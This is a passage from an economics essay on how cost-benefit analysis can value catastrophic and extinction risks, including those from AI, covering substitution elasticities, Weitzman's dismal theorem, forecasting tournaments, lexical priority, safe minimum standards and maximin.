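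| 90% | 2.7% | 4.1% | 21% | 85% |
| All | 3.0% | 5.9% | 100% | 100% |

Schelling's one-third loss of food costs between 1% and 1.5% unless food is very hard to replace. For a 90% loss, food's share is a poor guide to the cost, and for a total loss it is useless. The true elasticity is probably very low when people are close to starving, since no quantity of furniture or films replaces a meal. But the table leaves out people who would take up farming when food runs short. Given time, many would, and this would reduce the losses as long as the land could still grow crops.

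In 2019, David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi extended Hulten's theorem to large changes, where a good's share of spending changes as the loss grows. In the table, with s at 0.5, losing 90% of food makes it a hundred times as expensive relative to other goods and raises its share of spending from 3% to 24%. To find the total loss, an analyst has to add up many small losses, each weighted by the share at that stage. Using 3% throughout leaves out most of the damage. When Baqaee and Farhi allowed for changing shares, the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output almost tripled.

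Newer work suggests that industries often cannot easily replace their inputs. *The Macroeconomic Cost of Network Impedance* (2026) estimates an average elasticity of 0.49 across 174 American industries, with 86% of them below 1. In its model, random good and bad shocks of equal size lower productivity by 2.32% a year, because the bad shocks reduce productivity more than the good ones raise it. A loss that large would more than cancel ordinary productivity growth, so the size is hard to believe, but the direction agrees with Baqaee and Farhi.

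Low shares also hide who suffers when prices rise. Grain prices doubled or tripled between 2006 and 2007 after a small fall in supply, growing demand for biofuels and speculation. Most people in rich countries hardly noticed, because wheat accounts for perhaps 10 cents of a $2 loaf. Farley points out that poor families can spend half their income on food, and for them the increase meant malnutrition. Their losses barely register in world output because they had little to spend.

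### The World Bank's ecosystem collapse

In 2021 the World Bank published a much more detailed estimate, *The Economic Case for Nature*, by Johnson, Ruta and colleagues. They modelled a collapse in wild pollination, food from sea fisheries and timber from native forests. In their model, world GDP in 2030 was 2.3%, or $2.7 trillion, lower than it would have been without the collapse. Sub-Saharan Africa's GDP was 9.7% lower.

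The model lets farmers change crops, countries trade, and buyers switch to other products as prices rise. These adjustments are the main reason the world total is so small, and the model bases their strength on past responses to ordinary price changes. A collapse would push prices far outside that range, where substitution may be much harder. The model also assumes that the rest of nature keeps working, including the soils and fresh water that farmers need to adjust.

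The 2.3% figure is a plausible estimate of the cost of losing three services while everything else holds up. World output usually grows by more than that in a year, so anyone who read the figure as the cost of ecological collapse in general would conclude that the worst case is a delay of several months, much as Schelling did about farming. Dasgupta points out that nature's services depend on one another, which is a reason to doubt that three of them would collapse alone.

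### Survival before and after the event

Human survival is even less replaceable than critical natural capital because it multiplies everything else in both the formula from Leigh's lecture and Jones's model of AI risk.

Before any catastrophe, though, people do trade small changes in their chance of survival for money, as the person with $1 million did in the earlier model of payments. That person's expected wellbeing is the chance of survival multiplied by a survivor's wellbeing. With $1 million, a survivor's wellbeing is 0.909, and no amount of money can raise it above 1. No payment can therefore make up for a chance of survival of 0.909 or less, which is why the model's cut-off is a 1 in 11 risk of death.

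Economic growth makes survival more valuable. If the person in the model becomes twice as rich, the value of a statistical life rises from $10 million to about $42 million, because they have more to lose and each dollar matters less. The fourfold rise depends on the model's formula, whereas British guidance in effect assumes that the value of health grows only in line with income. Under either assumption, a society that AI makes richer should be willing to pay more for the same reduction in risk.

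Ecosystems near a threshold involve the same kind of trade. Draining one more hectare may slightly raise the chance that a whole wetland fails. An analyst can price that small increase in risk even if nothing could replace the wetland.

### Power grids and banks

Much of what AI might damage would be partly replaceable. Suppose an AI-assisted attack cuts a country's electricity supply by 80%. In 2013 the economist Lawrence Summers mocked the idea that losing 80% of electricity could not shrink the economy by more than about 3% because electricity was only 4% of the economy. With a 4% share, the formula gives a loss of 14% if s is 0.5 and 71% if s is 0.1.

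The length of the outage matters as much as the elasticity. In the first hours almost nothing replaces electricity, but over the following weeks people bring in generators, repair lines and move work elsewhere. If 71% of output stopped for two weeks, the country would lose about 2.7% of a year's output. The method that Summers mocked would give 0.12%. In a $1 trillion economy, those losses would be $27 billion and $1.2 billion, before counting any deaths. A rule to protect the grid could pass a cost-benefit test with the larger figure but fail with the smaller one.

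Evidence from past disruptions can narrow the range. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026) brings together estimates of how easily firms replace what they buy. Enghin Atalay's estimate for American industries implies an elasticity of about 0.2 or less between different types of input. Research on Japanese firms after the 2011 earthquake found an elasticity of 1.2 between individual suppliers, but only 0.6 between the materials firms buy and their own workers and equipment. A firm that lost one supplier could often switch to another, but it could not easily do without supplies. If an AI failure hit every supplier at once, perhaps because they all ran the same system, firms could not respond by switching suppliers.

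Banks and payment systems may be worse suited to the share method, because it can fail for them even when the shock is small. Hulten's theorem assumes an efficient economy. In the model of *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026), firms have incomplete information and carry debt, and the theorem holds only if borrowing costs nothing in every industry. Otherwise, trouble in an industry with a tiny share of output can do substantial harm to consumers. This theoretical result gives no estimate of the harm from an attack on banks, but it does mean that an appraiser should not assume the harm would be small just because banks account for a small share of output.

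The elasticity for any of these systems also depends on how far the damage spreads. A country that loses its grid can import transformers and fuel, and a bank that loses its records may be able to restore them from copies abroad. If every country lost its grid in the same week, none could import replacements from another, and the estimates from Japan would be far too optimistic.

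## Expected losses when the worst case has no limit

The loss from an attack on a power grid has a limit, but for a wider catastrophe an analyst must consider outcomes far worse than anything on record. Weitzman (2009) showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that for some risks the expected loss, the sum of all possible losses weighted by their probabilities, has no limit, so almost no amount spent on prevention would look too large. Economists have found good reasons to reject that conclusion, but the best of their arguments requires replacing the infinite loss with a number that nobody knows how to estimate.

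### The dismal theorem

The result, which Weitzman called the dismal theorem, begins with uncertainty about the scale of the damage. Let today's consumption be 1 and let c be consumption about two centuries from now, after subtracting climate damage. Then

ln c = m + s · z

where m is the expected change, z is a random shock and s is the scale that turns shocks into gains or losses. For climate change, s stands loosely for how strongly the planet warms in response to carbon dioxide. If analysts knew s, and z followed the familiar bell curve, extreme losses would be so improbable that they would hardly affect the total.

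In practice, analysts have to estimate s from a limited number of observations, n, and it may be much larger than it looks. Averaging over all its possible values spreads out the probabilities. The probability of a very large fall in ln c then shrinks only in proportion to

1 ÷ |ln c|^(n + k)

where k stands for what analysts knew before they saw any data. Economists call such a distribution fat-tailed, because the probabilities of extreme outcomes fall more slowly than exponentially. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it thin.

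The theorem also assumes that each further loss of consumption reduces wellbeing by more than the one before, without limit as consumption nears zero. In a common version, an extra unit is worth 1/c² when consumption is c. Suppose n + k is 10. An outcome with ln c at −20 is then about 1,000 times less likely than one at −10, but an extra unit of consumption there is worth about 485 million times more. The value keeps rising faster than the probability falls, so the sum of value times probability grows without limit as worse outcomes are included.

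*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) uses a simpler model that makes the growth easy to calculate. Warming of T degrees leaves 1/(1 + T) of consumption. Under this harsh assumption, 10°C of warming destroys 91% of consumption, compared with 19% in a standard climate model. The paper compares a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution that both give about a 10% chance of warming above 4.5°C. The chance of more than 20°C is 1.7% with the fat tail and 0.0045% with the thin one.

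For the loss of wellbeing, take

loss = (1/c² − 1) ÷ 2

so that losing 1% of consumption costs about 0.01, losing half costs 1.5 and losing 99% costs about 5,000. The table shows the expected loss when the analyst leaves out every outcome worse than a cut-off.

| Cut-off (share of consumption left) | Chance of a worse outcome, fat tail | Expected loss, thin tail | Expected loss, fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
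| 10% | 4.6% | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 0.2% | 6.0 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 6.0 | 99 |
| 0.01% | 0.0005% | 6.0 | 463 |

An analyst who stops at 1% has counted nearly all of the expected loss with the thin tail, but with the fat tail each further step multiplies the total by almost five, even though the outcomes it adds are extremely unlikely.

Weitzman thought that perhaps half a dozen other dangers, including "runaway computer systems", might have a comparable worst case. He worried less about asteroids than about the climate, because astronomers know a good deal about orbits and past collisions. AI is closer to climate change in this respect, since there is very little experience to rule out the worst outcomes.

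### Which assumption to give up

Pindyck accepted that the tail might be fat but rejected the formula for wellbeing. Zero consumption usually means death, which is extremely but not infinitely bad. An analyst could therefore cap the value of an extra unit of consumption, perhaps at the value of a statistical life, or at a large multiple of it to allow for future generations. The expected loss is then finite even with a fat tail.

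A limit on losses can even make the expected loss smaller with the fat tail than with the thin one. If no outcome counts as worse than losing 90% of consumption, the expected loss in the table's model is 5.5 with the fat tail and 5.7 with the thin one. If the limit is a 99% loss, the figures are 31 and 6. It is easy to make the expected loss finite by setting a limit, but the answer then depends on where the analyst sets it.

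In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) concluded that the theorem applies only under limited conditions. In a later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) rejected both the wellbeing formula and the fat tail. Suppose deflecting a killer asteroid would cost $10 trillion. Under the formula, society should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^20, which no government would do.

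Nordhaus tested for a fat tail by looking at ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than half in about 1% of cases, but the worst falls were rare enough to keep the expected loss finite unless people are more averse to risk than economists usually find. He also used Antarctic ice cores to argue that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by at most about 12°C.

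The ceiling on warming is useful evidence, but nothing similar exists for AI. The economic record is less reassuring, because a country in collapse could still trade with its neighbours and receive aid from them. The most extreme observations all came from Liberia, and there is no record of every country collapsing together. Nordhaus himself thought the theorem might apply to other dangers, such as asteroids and "robotic enslavement".

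Larry Karp, and separately John Horowitz and Andreas Lange, questioned whether the theorem matters for policy. It concerns the value of one more guaranteed unit of future consumption. If that value is infinite, society should set something aside for the future but need not set aside everything. A small guaranteed reserve would keep consumption above zero, and further units would then have a finite value.

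Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, replied that nobody can guarantee such a reserve against climate change. Cutting emissions only makes the worst outcomes less likely, and he showed that the expected loss can be infinite even then. With a standard damage formula and one plausible distribution for warming, the expected loss is infinite whenever the usual measure of risk aversion is above 1.5. The loss formula used for the table sets this measure at 3.

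Millner found only the objection to the wellbeing formula convincing, and it leaves a hard question about how a society should value a catastrophe. He showed that society's total loss can be infinite even if each person's loss is limited, because the most risk-averse people can dominate the sum. The theorem also ignores changes in population, but an appraisal of extinction has to include them.

Weitzman had expected the reply that losses must be finite. His own model sets a minimum level of consumption, which depends on how highly people value the survival of civilisation compared with a year's consumption. The table shows how much of their consumption people would give up to remove a 0.5% chance of its end:

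| Value of survival, in years of consumption | Share of consumption people would give up |
|---|---|
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

A value of 100 roughly matches ordinary estimates for a statistical life, and Weitzman thought the figure for civilisation should presumably be much higher. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he cared more about these basic ideas than about the particular form he gave them.

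The expected loss is therefore finite if losing civilisation has a finite value. Extinction is also simpler to appraise than the theorem suggests, because consumption can fall no further once everyone is dead. The fat tail ends in a single outcome with one probability and one value, but both numbers are very uncertain.

### More than one catastrophe

The value of preventing a catastrophe also depends on what other catastrophes people face. Most cost-benefit studies still cover only one risk, according to *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025). Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in 2015 that appraising risks one at a time can lead to bad decisions even if every appraisal is correct.

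Suppose society would permanently give up 20% of its consumption to remove the threat of an AI catastrophe, and the same to remove the threat of a pandemic. In both cases people would survive but be much poorer. For each threat, let w be the share they would give up and calculate

b = w ÷ (1 − w)

which is 0.25 here. In Martin and Pindyck's model, with a common value for risk aversion, these numbers add up across threats. The share people would give up to remove several threats together is

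total of b ÷ (1 + total of b)

For AI and pandemics together this is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 33%, which is less than the 40% obtained by adding their separate values. Once one threat has gone, removing the other is worth 17% of the consumption that remains. If each programme costs 18%, both pass when the government appraises them separately, but it should choose only one. A third programme, against an equally serious threat of nuclear war, would be worth 14% if the other two threats had gone. The value falls because people who expect a safer and richer future have less to fear from any one remaining loss.

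The effect is tiny when the amounts are small. If removing each threat were worth 0.2% of consumption, removing two would be worth 0.399% rather than 0.4%. A government can therefore appraise a cheap rule on AI security without first deciding its policy on pandemics, but it would need to decide that policy before appraising a rule that would eliminate a large part of AI's economic benefits.

Threats of extinction can interact in the opposite way. Suppose AI and an engineered virus each have an independent 50% chance of killing everyone this century. Removing one threat raises the chance of survival from 25% to 50%, and removing the other then raises it to 100%. The second step adds twice as much as the first because preventing one extinction is worth more when another is unlikely to follow. An appraisal therefore has to separate catastrophes that leave survivors from those that don't.

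### A tiny chance of destroying the Earth

Physicists faced an extreme case of this problem when they prepared to smash gold nuclei together at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some people feared that the collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would turn the matter around it into more of the same until it had consumed the Earth. Theory suggested that this was impossible. Two teams also looked for evidence from similar collisions that happen naturally in space, such as those the Moon has survived for 4.5 billion years.

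The teams used such evidence to calculate upper limits on the chance of disaster over the experiment's ten years. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied these limits by the world's population, then about 6 billion. The last column below applies EPA's central value for a statistical life, $10.7 million, to everyone on Earth.

| Upper limit on the chance | Expected deaths | Expected cost |
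|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 | $1.3 million |
| 2 in 100 million | 120 | $1.3 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 | $642 billion |

If the experiment were worth $1 billion after equipment and staff costs, it would easily pass at the first probability, narrowly fail at the second and fail badly at the third. The first and third probabilities in the table both come from the Moon's survival, under different assumptions about how strangelets would form, while the second comes from other evidence.

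Kent stressed that these were upper limits and that the true risk might well be zero. But anyone who relies on the limit alone has to be willing to go ahead even if the risk is that high. He thought no government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. One team wrote in an early draft that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", and withdrew the remark after he objected.

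Kent also calculated what risk of killing the whole population would be consistent with British rules on nuclear waste, which allow a yearly chance of at most 1 in a million of killing about five people. The equivalent risk is about 1 in 10^15 a year, or 1 in 10^22 if the people who might live over the next billion years count too. Even the most favourable limit in the table is about 2,000 times higher than the weaker of these standards allows.

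Some officials preferred an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, roughly 1 in a billion a year. Kent objected that an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not defend itself by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

A better objection is that Kent's standards leave out the benefits of an experiment, which might lead to a discovery that saves millions of lives. The chance of that could easily be greater than 1 in 10^15. Kent accepted this in part, though he noted that benefits can justify a risk without making it negligible. Likewise, an analyst who counts a remote chance that AI causes extinction should also count a remote chance that it prevents extinction from another cause.

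The judge Richard Posner discussed high-energy collider experiments in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* recounts his argument that cost-benefit analysis is useful for extinction risks even when analysts can only put wide limits on the probabilities. The analysis can at least show which disagreements matter. In the collider case, though, the limits differ by a factor of 500,000, and the decision depends almost entirely on which one the analyst believes.

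Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, considered how judges should handle lawsuits to stop the Large Hadron Collider, which opponents feared would create a black hole. The suits failed on questions of jurisdiction. Every physicist who could testify had a personal stake, either in a scientific career or in surviving. Johnson proposed that judges look for signs that the experts might be wrong, such as weak theory, careless work or bias.

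That advice is sensible because a mistake in the argument can be far more likely than the disaster. If a safety study concludes that the risk is 2 in 100 billion, but 1 in 1,000 such studies contains a serious error, the possibility of error matters much more than the study's figure. The colliders have since run for years without causing a disaster, but that can't show which of the limits was closest to the truth.

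### Where the probabilities for AI come from

AI has no natural record comparable to the Moon's survival through billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions, and no accepted theory implies that the risk is zero. Most published probabilities therefore come from asking people, as in the survey of AI researchers that found medians of 5% and 10%.

A 2022 forecasting tournament produced much lower numbers. More than 200 people spent four months on it, including specialists and "superforecasters", who have a strong record of predicting ordinary events. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* lists their main answers. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000.

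| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups' forecasts differ by a factor of 8 for extinction by 2100 but by a factor of 200 for extinction by 2030, so the groups disagree most about the years a new rule would affect first. The forecasts also predate nearly all the systems a regulator would appraise today.

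Neither group is clearly more reliable. Specialists know more about the technology, but people who already worry about AI may be more likely to specialise in its risks. Superforecasters have proved accurate on questions that resolve within months or a few years, but extinction is a different kind of question because nobody could score the forecasts if it happened.

The choice between the superforecasters' and the specialists' probabilities can decide an appraisal. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* uses the superforecasters' 0.73% and values a 1% relative reduction in the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at $8.4 billion for the United States. With the specialists' 5%, the same calculation gives about $58 billion. A rule that achieved this reduction for $20 billion would therefore pass a cost-benefit test only with the specialists' probability.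 An agency could avoid choosing by using break-even analysis, which calculates how high the probability would have to be for the benefits to equal the costs, or maximin, which compares policies only by their worst outcomes.

Forecasters can also assess only dangers that someone has thought of. In the tournament, the forecast chances of extinction by 2100 from AI, nuclear war, disease and natural disasters added up to about 0.5%, but the forecast for extinction from any cause was 1%. The gap may come partly from inconsistent forecasts and partly from an allowance for unlisted dangers.

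Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to find dangers that nobody has yet imagined. One team writes a detailed story of a possible AI catastrophe. Insurance underwriters, working separately, then estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do. An agency publishes the story and the revised estimate of the risk, and the process starts again with a new story. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. A government programme has asked them to estimate their losses from an attack that has never happened, in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

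In one of the AI stories, a terrorist uses a chemistry model to design a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 passengers on the New York subway. An underwriter can examine each step and estimate the medical costs, which is easier than giving a single probability for "AI catastrophe". Carpenter and colleagues expect the method to curb excessive pessimism as well as complacency, because a frightening story may look much less likely once someone spells out every step.

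However, the more exactly a story specifies the place, weapon and number of victims, the less likely it becomes, so an agency needs many stories and must avoid counting the same danger twice. The method suits attacks on cities, power grids and banks better than extinction, because underwriters have experience with hospital bills and interrupted business but none with a loss that no one survives. The proposal's mathematical model also assumes that the average loss is finite, so someone still has to put a value on the loss of civilisation.

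## Rules that put survival before everything else

Anyone who thinks every figure for the loss of civilisation is arbitrary may prefer a rule that doesn't need one. The simplest is lexical priority, under which any gain in the first good outweighs every possible gain in the second. Dictionaries order words in the same way, since the second letter matters only when the first letters match. A government that gave survival lexical priority would always choose the policy with the better chance of survival, and would consider incomes, health and everything else only to break an exact tie.

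### Why survival then has no price

Expected-utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, excludes such a ranking by assuming continuity. Take three outcomes. In the best, humanity survives and everyone is $1,000 richer. In the middle one, humanity survives with today's incomes. In the worst, it dies out. Continuity means that for some probability p between 0 and 1, the middle outcome is exactly as good as a gamble between the other two:

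value of middle = p × value of best + (1 − p) × value of worst

At $10 million per statistical life, p is about 0.9999, because $1,000 makes up for a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. Under lexical priority, no value of p makes the gamble and the middle outcome equally good. The gamble is worse if p is even slightly below 1, because it then carries some risk of extinction, and better if p is exactly 1, because the best outcome is then certain. No sum of money therefore makes up for any risk of extinction, however small.

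Breaking this assumption is not obviously a mistake. Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, notes that many people think nobody should risk a severe loss for a minor benefit, whatever the odds. Counting extinction as an infinite loss is the quickest way to put this priority into the usual formula, but it works badly. Smith imagines a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three drugs would cure the disease, but their risks of a fatal reaction are 20%, 1% and 1 in 100 million. If death counts as an infinite loss, the formula rates the drugs as equally bad, because any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinity. Yet the doctor should plainly choose the safest. The remedy is to keep two scores, one for survival and one for everything else, and to compare the survival scores first.

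### A trillion dollars for one chance in a trillion

Even with two scores, lexical priority can give results that are hard to accept. Suppose a rule costs $1 trillion and lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. With 8 billion people alive, it prevents 0.008 expected deaths, worth about $86,000 at EPA's central value. Lexical priority requires the government to adopt the rule, even though the benefit would still be less than the cost if an analyst multiplied it by a million to account for later generations.

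As a defender might reply, $1 trillion would probably reduce the risk by more if the government spent it on preparing for pandemics, and that would be a reason to reject this particular rule. But the money would then have to go to pandemic preparations, and any further money to the next best way of preventing extinction. Schools and hospitals would receive funds only to the extent that they helped humanity survive. Benefits other than survival would almost never affect a decision, because two policies hardly ever have exactly the same effect on the chance of extinction. Even the choice between two bus routes might change that chance by an immeasurably small amount.

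Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers whether a less demanding version could avoid this problem. If priority applied only when a loss was certain, it would never apply, since almost nothing is certain. If it applied only above some threshold, it could allow each of several risks separately but forbid them in combination. With a threshold of 1 in a million, it would allow either of two AI projects that each add a risk of 0.6 in a million, whether or not the other goes ahead, but forbid doing both. Criminal courts have the same problem. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person can still accept a little doubt about each defendant, but a system that convicts thousands of people this way will almost certainly punish some innocent ones.

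A government could avoid the inconsistency by applying the threshold to the total risk from all projects. It would then have to divide the permitted risk among them, which would require something very like a price on risk.

Several philosophers have tried to defend priority in other ways. Chad Lee-Stronach argued in *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) that priority can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. Smith builds on that work by ignoring some risks, chosen by how abnormal the event would be rather than how improbable. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, found that none of the four leading models met five reasonable requirements, and proposed another model.

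Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, showed that every theory of risky choice must do one of three unattractive things: chase enormous gains at arbitrarily long odds, give up arbitrarily large gains to prevent a tiny increase in risk, or allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. A rule that gives survival strict priority does the second. One strange verdict in an extreme case is therefore not enough to refute it, but an agency using it would get strange verdicts in nearly every appraisal.

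### Rights, refusals and preconditions

The case for putting survival first often starts from rights. Ronald Dworkin held that a government must not infringe a person's rights in order to benefit society as a whole. On this view, a company that exposes everyone to a risk of death wrongs them even if the total gains exceed the total losses. Part of the argument still applies when an action changes only people's chance of dying, because they can object to a 1-in-10,000 risk that somebody else imposes on them for profit. But a right never to bear any risk from others would forbid driving, so the right has to be weaker, such as a right to a limit on the risk, a say in the decision or compensation. The argument also applies better to a developer who creates a danger than to a government deciding how much to spend on reducing a danger that already exists.

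Other defenders argue that survival and money are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures both. Sagoff has argued that people judge environmental policy as citizens, by what they think is right, and that what they would pay as consumers does not measure those judgments. The philosopher John O'Neill added that some commitments, such as friendship, partly consist in refusing to trade them for any amount of money. This may help explain why some survey respondents refuse to name any price.

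Two goods can be incommensurable, however, meaning that no common scale measures both, without either outranking the other. Parents who would not sell a child for any sum still accept the small risk of driving that child to swimming lessons. When only the probability of a loss changes, incommensurability is a better argument for using public debate to decide which risks are tolerable than for refusing all trade-offs.

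The argument most specific to extinction, that survival is a precondition rather than one value among others, fails when only probabilities change. Under Leigh's formula, nothing can make up for certain extinction, but if a project lowers the chance of survival from 100% to 99%, a rise of just over 1% in the wellbeing of survivors is enough to compensate. That rise may still be hard to achieve, because the survivors include all later generations, and a project that mainly enriches people now alive may come nowhere near raising total wellbeing by 1%.

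### Safe minimum standards

Conservation economists have developed a more practical form of priority. In 1952 Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a safe minimum standard for resources that people can use up irreversibly. Bishop and Scott explain in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics* that he began with the idea of a critical zone, in which a species has so few members or so little habitat left that it may not recover. The standard is to stay out of that zone, while ordinary trade-offs continue above it. Ciriacy-Wantrup compared the cost of following the standard to an insurance premium, which people pay to avoid a large loss even when they can't say exactly how likely it is.

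Bishop (1977), in *The Economics of Endangered Species*, applied the idea to the California condor, a vulture with a remaining population of about 50. Its last major nesting area was also promising for oil and gas. He estimated that leaving the area undeveloped would cost about $3 million a year, perhaps 1% of what Americans spent on chewing gum. He compared the cost with other spending instead of estimating what the condor was worth, because nobody could know what science might one day learn from it.

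The safe minimum standard allows exceptions. *Endangered Species and Uncertainty* (Bishop, 1978) called for avoiding extinction unless the social costs are unacceptably large, and treated the acceptable level as a question of fairness between generations. The economists Alan Randall and Michael Farmer wanted any exception to require a "serious and searching decision process". *Implementing the Safe Minimum Standard Approach* (Berrens, Brookshire and colleagues, 1998) studied endangered fish in the Colorado and Virgin rivers and found the US Endangered Species Act consistent with the approach. The act also allows exceptions. Congress amended it in 1978 so that a high-level committee could grant exemptions, after protection of a small fish called the snail darter held up the Tellico Dam in Tennessee.

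A safe minimum standard for AI might forbid companies to run systems that their operators could not reliably shut down. Regulators would weigh costs and benefits as usual for systems that met the standard. This approach puts the burden of argument on whoever wants an exception, and it does not require anyone to put a monetary value on civilisation. But nobody knows exactly where the critical zone for AI begins, whereas biologists can count condors. Ciriacy-Wantrup also expected most standards to be cheap, because a species can survive with a small population and habitat. A standard that blocked the most useful AI systems could be very expensive, which would give developers good reason to invoke the escape clause.

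### A limit still has a price

A shadow price is the cost of tightening a fixed limit by one unit. Suppose a government limits the total extinction risk from new AI projects to 3 in a billion a year. Four projects each add 1 in a billion, but their benefits differ:

| Project | Yearly benefit | Total benefit, including projects above |
|---|---|---|
| A | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| B | $30 billion | $80 billion |
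| C | $12 billion | $92 billion |
| D | $5 billion | $97 billion |

The government gets the most from its limit by approving A, B and C. If it tightened the limit to 2 in a billion, it would lose project C:

shadow price = $92 billion − $80 billion = $12 billion

Raising the limit to 4 in a billion would gain only $5 billion, from project D. If the government knew these figures when it chose the limit, it was willing to give up $5 billion to avoid a further risk of 1 in a billion, but not $12 billion. With 8 billion people alive, that risk amounts to eight expected deaths. The limit therefore implies a value between about $600 million and $1.5 billion per expected death, even if the officials never discussed one. That is roughly 60 to 140 times EPA's central value.

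A shadow price measures what a limit costs, which is not always what people think safety is worth. If officials chose the limit without knowing the costs, the shadow price is not evidence of how much they value safety. If the projects together added less risk than the limit allowed, the shadow price would be zero. Still, governments can use shadow prices to put a cost on a target, as some do with carbon, and to compare limits. Suppose a similar limit on laboratories that handle dangerous viruses costs only $1 billion to tighten by 1 in a billion. The government could tighten that limit and approve project D, which would leave the total risk unchanged and gain $4 billion.

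An escape clause also sets a maximum price. If a society would protect the condor for $3 million a year but not for $3 billion, it has placed a finite value on the bird, somewhere between those sums. Bishop and Scott accept this and describe the standard as a "soft constraint" that reveals the "price tag" of fully protecting later generations. The standard does change the order of work, since the analyst calculates the cost of safety before officials decide whether it is too high.

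### Choosing without probabilities

Setting a limit on extinction risk still requires an estimate of that risk, and the estimates for AI are poor. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) discusses cases in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. The economist Frank Knight distinguished such uncertainty from measurable risk in 1921.

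Treating every outcome as equally likely does not help, because the probabilities then depend on how the analyst divides the outcomes. In an example from Bishop and Scott, a dam may wipe out a fish species. With two outcomes, extinction and survival, the chance of extinction is 1/2. It falls to 1/3 if the analyst counts survival in the old spawning grounds and survival in new ones as separate outcomes.

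The maximin rule picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, without using probabilities. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between two offers. The first leads to either getting $100 or being shot, and the second to either getting $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin picks the second offer, and most people would agree if they had no idea of the odds.

Gardiner used three conditions from John Rawls to defend a version of the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying protection against serious harm. The conditions are: nobody has reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, and the other options could end in something unacceptable. Gardiner added that the threat has to be realistic, which requires a rough judgement of likelihood.

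Sunstein rejects two familiar objections to maximin. The first, that it implies infinite risk aversion, assumes that probabilities are available. The second is that probabilities are always available, because every choice reveals what a person believes about the odds. Sunstein answers that his two Labradors also make choices about cars and strangers, and those choices don't reveal the true odds.

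He takes the drawbacks of maximin more seriously. If a technology could gain society $2 billion a year at best and lose it $10 million at worst, maximin would ban it, which makes little sense if society can easily bear the loss. A society that spent heavily to remove every conceivable catastrophe might also have nothing left for dangers that were less extreme but 90% likely. Precautions can create new risks whose probabilities are just as uncertain. Eliminating the worst cases for AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, including what he calls "miracles". Rawls's condition that people care little about the gains is therefore hard to meet for AI.

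He settles on a compromise in which maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's and avoiding it costs relatively little. Where catastrophe is a real possibility and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, even if they later prove excessive. Judging this requires rough estimates of how good and bad the outcomes could be, so it is still a kind of cost-benefit analysis.

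The maximin case for precaution also assumes that the precaution works. Ready and Bishop (1991), in *Endangered Species and the Safe Minimum Standard*, found two equally plausible ways to model the choice of whether to preserve a species. Maximin favours preservation in one and extinction in the other. Suppose keeping a species costs $3 million and a disease would cost $300 million. If the species certainly contains a cure but the disease may never come, the worst case is $3 million with the species and $300 million without it, so maximin favours preservation. If the disease is already here but the species may not contain a cure, the worst case is $303 million with the species and $300 million without it, so maximin favours extinction. Most AI rules resemble the uncertain cure because they might fail. The worst case with such a rule is a catastrophe plus the cost of the rule, so strict maximin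 would reject it.

In practice, analysts know something about the probability of an AI catastrophe but can't state it exactly. Some decision theorists recommend using the least favourable probability within a credible range. For the $20 billion rule discussed earlier, that is the specialists' forecast, and the rule would pass the cost-benefit test. But the analyst should be equally cautious about how well the rule works, and if the credible range for its effect includes zero, the rule fails again.

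### Do states have a legal duty to act?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already requires states to regulate the risk of extinction from AI. They argue that the precautionary principle, as stated in the 1992 Rio Declaration, is now a general principle of international law that applies beyond the environment. They combine it with the right to life, which they describe as the right from which others flow. Human rights law generally binds states and not companies, so the state's duty to protect life has to cover private AI developers.

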